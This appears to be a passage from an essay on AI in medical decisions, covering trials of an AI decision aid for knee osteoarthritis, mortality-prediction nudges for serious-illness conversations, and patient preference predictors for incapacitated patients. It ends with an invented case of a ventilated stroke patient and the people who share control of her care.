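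*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the aid at a university clinic in Austin, Texas, which analysed 129 patients. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial there with 201 patients. In both trials, the comparison group received only the educational part of the intervention.

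| | 2021: full aid | 2021: education only | 2025: full aid | 2025: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision process (out of 100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Patients giving top marks for shared decision-making | 88% | 53% | 68% | 59% |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 27.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |

The first row comes from questions about whether the clinic offered patients a choice, discussed the pros and cons and asked what they preferred. The aid clearly improved these scores in both trials. In the 2025 trial, patients with the aid were also more likely to get the treatment they had preferred (91% compared with 76%) and had fewer regrets six to nine months later. The second row comes from a different questionnaire, about how hard the clinicians tried to explain, listen and take the patient's priorities into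 account. The aid made a clear difference to these scores only in 2021. By 2025 the comparison group already averaged 25 out of 27, which left little room to improve.

Neither trial can separate the effect of the AI from that of the rest of the aid. Patients with the full aid got both the predictions and the questions about their preferences, and the questions may account for most of the effect. Patients also knew which version they had. One 2025 result is hard to take at face value. Six to nine months later, patients with the aid scored 69.5 out of 100 for knee health, compared with 47.0 for the others. Even if each operation added 50 points and other treatment added none, ten more operations per hundred patients would raise the average by only five points. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients with the aid were more engaged and kept to their treatment better, but the gap remains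 largely unexplained.

The aid also gives odds only for surgery, because everyone in the model's training data had had the operation. Patients see personal odds for surgery but only general advice about exercise or weight loss. In each trial, more patients had surgery with the aid than without it, though the difference could have been chance. When the two trials are combined, 24% of patients with the aid had surgery, compared with 14% without it, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in 50. This calculation is rough and was made after the fact, and the extra operations may have been good decisions by people who would otherwise have put up with the pain. But even an aid that asks patients for their values can influence their choice by giving personal odds for only one option.

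### Predictions that start a conversation

A decision aid helps only after someone has raised the subject, and when an illness is fatal, often nobody does. Most people with cancer die without a documented *serious-illness conversation*, in which a clinician asks what they understand about their illness and what matters to them. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reports that predicting death is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care. Some hospitals have used these predictions to prompt doctors to have the conversation.

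The largest trial, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), included 20,506 patients at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania. An algorithm flagged patients with a predicted risk of at least 10% of dying within six months. Clinicians received weekly emails comparing them with their colleagues, lists of flagged patients with upcoming visits, and a text message on the morning of each visit. The clinics adopted the system in a random order, so the researchers could compare visits before and after adoption.

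By the end of the study, 35% of the flagged patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the rest. Most flagged patients were still alive, so a flag can reasonably prompt a conversation, but it would be dangerous for a doctor to treat it as a verdict. The prompts quadrupled the share of flagged visits that included a conversation, but 86% still did not include one. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, said in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that a small number of physicians accounted for most of the increase. Others doubted that the algorithm had picked the right patients.

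*Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 physicians and 314 patients, in which hospital doctors were alerted by email and pager when a model predicted that a patient might die soon. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Tennessee, in which a scoring rule taken from medical guidelines identified 562 patients at 15 clinics. In half the clinics, a referral to palliative care went ahead unless the doctor objected within 48 hours.

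| Trial | What the researchers counted | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manz and colleagues | Flagged visits with a serious-illness conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Patients whose own physician documented a conversation | 19.6% | 34.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Patients with a conversation documented by any clinician | 42.8% | 52.8% (not significant) |
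| Parikh and colleagues | Patients seen by palliative care | 8.3% | 43.9% |

The Duke hospital figures (the two middle rows) suggest that some alerted physicians had conversations that a colleague would otherwise have had, but the trial was too small to rule out a real overall increase.

The Tennessee trial is more informative about control. Doctors blocked the referral for about 31 of 296 patients. A nurse then offered the other 265 a visit, and 99 did not accept. Some of them may have been hard to reach, since only four gave a reason for declining. Patients' responses therefore stopped far more referrals than the doctors' veto did. But whoever made referral the default had the most influence, because that decision raised the share of patients seen from 8% to 44%.

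Sending patients a letter that invites them to start the conversation has not worked as well as prompting doctors. The ASCO Post's *Two pronged nudges result in timely conversations around priorities of cancer care* describes a newer trial by Manz that enrolled 1,051 patients starting treatment for a cancer with a poor outlook. EMJ's *‘Nudges’ Foster End-of-Life Conversations in Cancer* (2026) reports that 10.7% of patients had a conversation about their priorities within 60 days when no one was prompted, 10.6% when only the patient was, 16.7% when only the clinician was, and 17.3% when both were.

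Evidence also suggests that naming an alternative affects care more than giving the odds, perhaps because a family that hears only a percentage does not realise there is a decision to make. In *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, Courtright, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 3,500 intensive care stays, without AI. The records system asked some doctors to write down the patient's likely condition in six months and others to record whether they had offered treatment aimed only at comfort. The prompt about comfort care led to earlier comfort-care orders (after 3.6 days instead of 4.5) and more discharges to hospice, while the researchers reported no such changes from the prompt about prognosis alone. None of the prompts shortened hospital stays.

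In both the Pennsylvania and Tennessee trials, fewer patients in the prompted group received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks. Cancer specialists regard such late treatment as poor care, and it usually is. But neither trial measured whether patients got the treatment they wanted, and quality of life did not improve in Tennessee. McDougall's point also applies to this measure, because counting less treatment as success reflects a value judgment that a patient hoping to reach a daughter's wedding may not share.

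### Who decides when the patient cannot

A recorded conversation matters most once the patient cannot speak. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, describes the usual order of authority. Ideally the patient has left a living will, also called an advance directive. Otherwise relatives or a legal representative work out what she would have wanted. In an emergency, if none of them is available, the doctors act in her best interests. The person who decides for her is called the *surrogate*. Most ethicists expect surrogates to use "substituted judgement", which means choosing as the patient would have chosen, and to act in her best interests when nobody knows what she would have chosen.

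The legal force of a patient's written plans and appointed proxy differs between countries. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) notes that where its authors work, doctors making decisions about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests but do not have to follow her written plans or her proxy.

Surrogates are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains how researchers test them. Patients say which treatments they would want in invented situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predict the answers. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time across 16 studies with 2,595 pairs. Random guessing would get 50% of yes-or-no questions right. The surrogates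 were more accurate about the patient's current health (79%) than about dementia (58%), when families are more likely to have to decide.

*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that, in the same research, surrogates chosen by the patient were no better than next of kin at predicting the patient's wishes, and that discussing the subject beforehand made no significant difference. Families also overestimate how well they know these wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, a Swiss study of 667 people aged 50 and over, more than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the question.

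These studies test only prediction, but some families are not trying to predict what the patient would choose. In a study that *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites, 78% of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. About 30% of patients also change their end-of-life preferences in unexpected ways, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026).

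### How a prognosis can sway a family

Surrogates who are unsure what the patient wanted will rely heavily on the odds of recovery. After a severe brain injury, they often have to decide whether to withdraw life support, and low odds can be enough for them to choose withdrawal.

*Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Godeiro Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38 doctors and other staff in neurocritical care. About 65% thought AI predictions could help in discussions about withdrawing treatment, and 58% thought they could reduce variation between clinicians. But 87% worried about relying on the predictions too much, 76% about errors in the underlying data, and 58% that families would mistrust them. In written answers, respondents focused most on how a prediction would affect their conversations with families. The survey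 is small and asks only about opinions, so it cannot show how families react. The most common worry, overreliance, has some support from the experiment in which harmful AI advice swayed physicians on neurocritical cases.

Earlier decisions to stop treatment can make a prognosis look too bleak. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients with similar injuries. Doctors and families withdrew life support from 60, who died, and 10 of the other 40 recovered. Software trained on these records would estimate a 10% chance of recovery, but 25% of the patients whose treatment continued recovered. The real chance for a new patient whose treatment continues is probably somewhere between the two, since doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the sickest patients. If her family stops treatment because of the 10% estimate, her death will be added to the records and make the estimate look correct.

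### Predicting what the patient would want

Software might also predict the patient's wishes. In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), they suggested surveying many people about their backgrounds, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose.

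*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning, which drew on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted preferences correctly up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as a typical surrogate, although the questions differed from those in the surrogate studies.

If a surrogate and a software predictor are about equally accurate, the predictor helps mostly when the two agree. Suppose patients split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the surrogate is right 68% of the time, the predictor is right 70.6% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 57% of cases, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time. In the other 43%, the predictor is right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The predictor would therefore give a doctor some help in settling a family's doubts,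 but almost none in deciding whether to overrule the family.

Critics object that even an accurate prediction of this kind fails to respect the patient, because it relies on what other people want. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own words, such as emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. Their opening example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Her own writing might suggest that she would want it, even if most women of her age and background would refuse it.

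Earp and colleagues would let surrogates decide how to use the prediction wherever the law gives them authority, and would ask people in advance whether they want a prediction made. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning how often surrogates guess wrong.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against personalised models that predict a patient's preferences from her own writing. If the writing contains her views on the treatment in question, her family and doctors should read it directly. They could then see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, context that is lost when a model is trained on it. If the writing contains nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from the general population but still sounds like her. Marchegiani would rather have software search the patient's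 writing and show the relevant passages word for word.

The second half of this dilemma seems stronger to me. The first half overlooks intermediate cases, where no single message settles the matter but hundreds of remarks about independence, religion and hospitals are informative together. A search tool could show those remarks too, though a family might not manage to weigh them all. A grieving family would find it very hard to doubt a fluent answer in the patient's own voice, and that risk seems a good enough reason to start with the search tool.

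In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that nobody has yet completed and formally tested a full prototype of their proposed software for predicting a patient's preferences. They point to a model that predicted people's survey answers with about 85% accuracy after reading interviews with them. Marchegiani answers that this model was given the interview transcripts as input, whereas the proposed software would have to learn from years of scattered messages through training. Earp and colleagues also mention that the software could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well enough to correct it, a use that avoids much of the dispute.

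Even choosing what such software should predict involves a value judgement. In a post for BMJ, developers of a resuscitation assistant asked whether to train it on the orders patients had, the orders they would have wanted, or the orders they would have agreed with a doctor. Only the first is easy to find in hospital records. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of mistrust with historical causes. Software trained on those orders could treat a patient's mistrust of hospitals as a wish for every treatment.

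In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people with experience as surrogates supported using a predictor. They still thought that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

### One patient and five views

Ruth, an invented patient, is 76. Five days after a large bleed in her brain, she is unconscious and on a ventilator in intensive care.

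| Source | View | Formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Prognosis software | 4% chance of living independently in a year | None |
| Physician | Too early to tell, so wait another week | Orders tests and treatment |
| Ruth's directive, nine years old | No life support without a reasonable hope of recovering her mind | Binding in some countries if it clearly applies |
| Husband, her legal surrogate | Continue everything | Consents or refuses for her |
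| Daughter | Her mother would want to stop | None |

The physician is the first person who can change the outcome once the software reports its figure. She can see that the 4% is Ruth's chance of living independently, whereas Ruth wrote about recovering her mind. Some people who never live independently still recognise their families and enjoy their company. Ruth's chance of recovering that much might be 15%, but the software does not calculate it. Reading out the 4% without explaining this may end the discussion before it starts, but withholding it would deprive the family of information they might want.

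She can also reduce the sedatives and examine Ruth again, which gives her evidence that the software lacked. In this respect she meets all four conditions of control. But she cannot judge whether Ruth would accept a 15% chance and the disability likely to come with it.

Ruth tried to answer that in her directive, but it has no effect until somebody finds it. Her daughter brings it from home on the sixth day. Hospitals often fail to record such wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their files only 30.2% of the time. Even after the directive is found, someone has to decide whether 15% is a "reasonable hope". Where directives are binding, whoever interprets that phrase comes close to making the decision.

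A tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for longer-term ventilation, then requires the husband's consent, and his refusal would effectively end the attempt. His authority is limited, because he is supposed to choose as Ruth would. If his choice contradicts Ruth's directive, the physician or daughter could ask the hospital's ethics committee, or eventually a court, to review it. Like Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, the daughter has evidence and may be right, but she can only persuade or appeal.

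A preference predictor would help the family less than they might hope. If it also predicted that Ruth would choose to stop, the daughter would have another argument, but when its prediction differs from the husband's view, it is right little more than half the time.

While they argue, the ventilator keeps running, so delay favours the husband. It can also close off a choice. If Ruth begins to breathe by herself but never wakes, removing the ventilator will no longer let her die. The family would then have to decide about her feeding tube, which many people find harder. Withdrawing too early is worse in another way, since nobody can correct it. At the end, a physician has to write the order and staff have to remove the tube. (If Ruth had an implanted defibrillator, someone would have to switch that off separately.)

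### Whether sharing strengthens control

Sharing the decision makes sense because no one at Ruth's bedside could make it well alone. The physician understands the brain scan, her daughter found the directive, and her husband has the authority to decide. The tracking condition requires care to respond to the patient's reasons, which often only her relatives can supply. The woman whose addiction score included her pet's medication would have been better off if somebody had listened to her.

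The case against sharing the decision is that several people may each be able to block it while none feels responsible for making it. The physician can say that the family decided, the husband can say that the doctors gave him the odds, and both can point to the software. Preference predictors could make this worse. One argument for them is that surrogates would no longer feel that a death was their decision alone. That would be a kindness to people in great distress, but it could also mean that nobody accepts responsibility for the outcome, which would leave the tracing condition unmet.

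When people share a decision, one person's mistake can also mislead the others, as when a nurse following a script talked two junior doctors out of stopping an unsafe recommendation. Relatives and physicians can mislead each other in the same way. Involving more people helps only if they bring different evidence, and five people who have all heard the same 4% figure may be repeating one source.

Everyone can contribute evidence about Ruth's condition and wishes, but not everyone needs a veto over the decision. A hospital could ask the family and physician to agree, on the sixth day, to continue treatment for one more week. They would write down what counts as improvement, such as Ruth following a simple instruction once the sedatives have worn off, and who will decide if she does not improve. The husband would keep his authority and the daughter could still appeal, but ventilation would no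 longer continue simply because nobody had made a decision.
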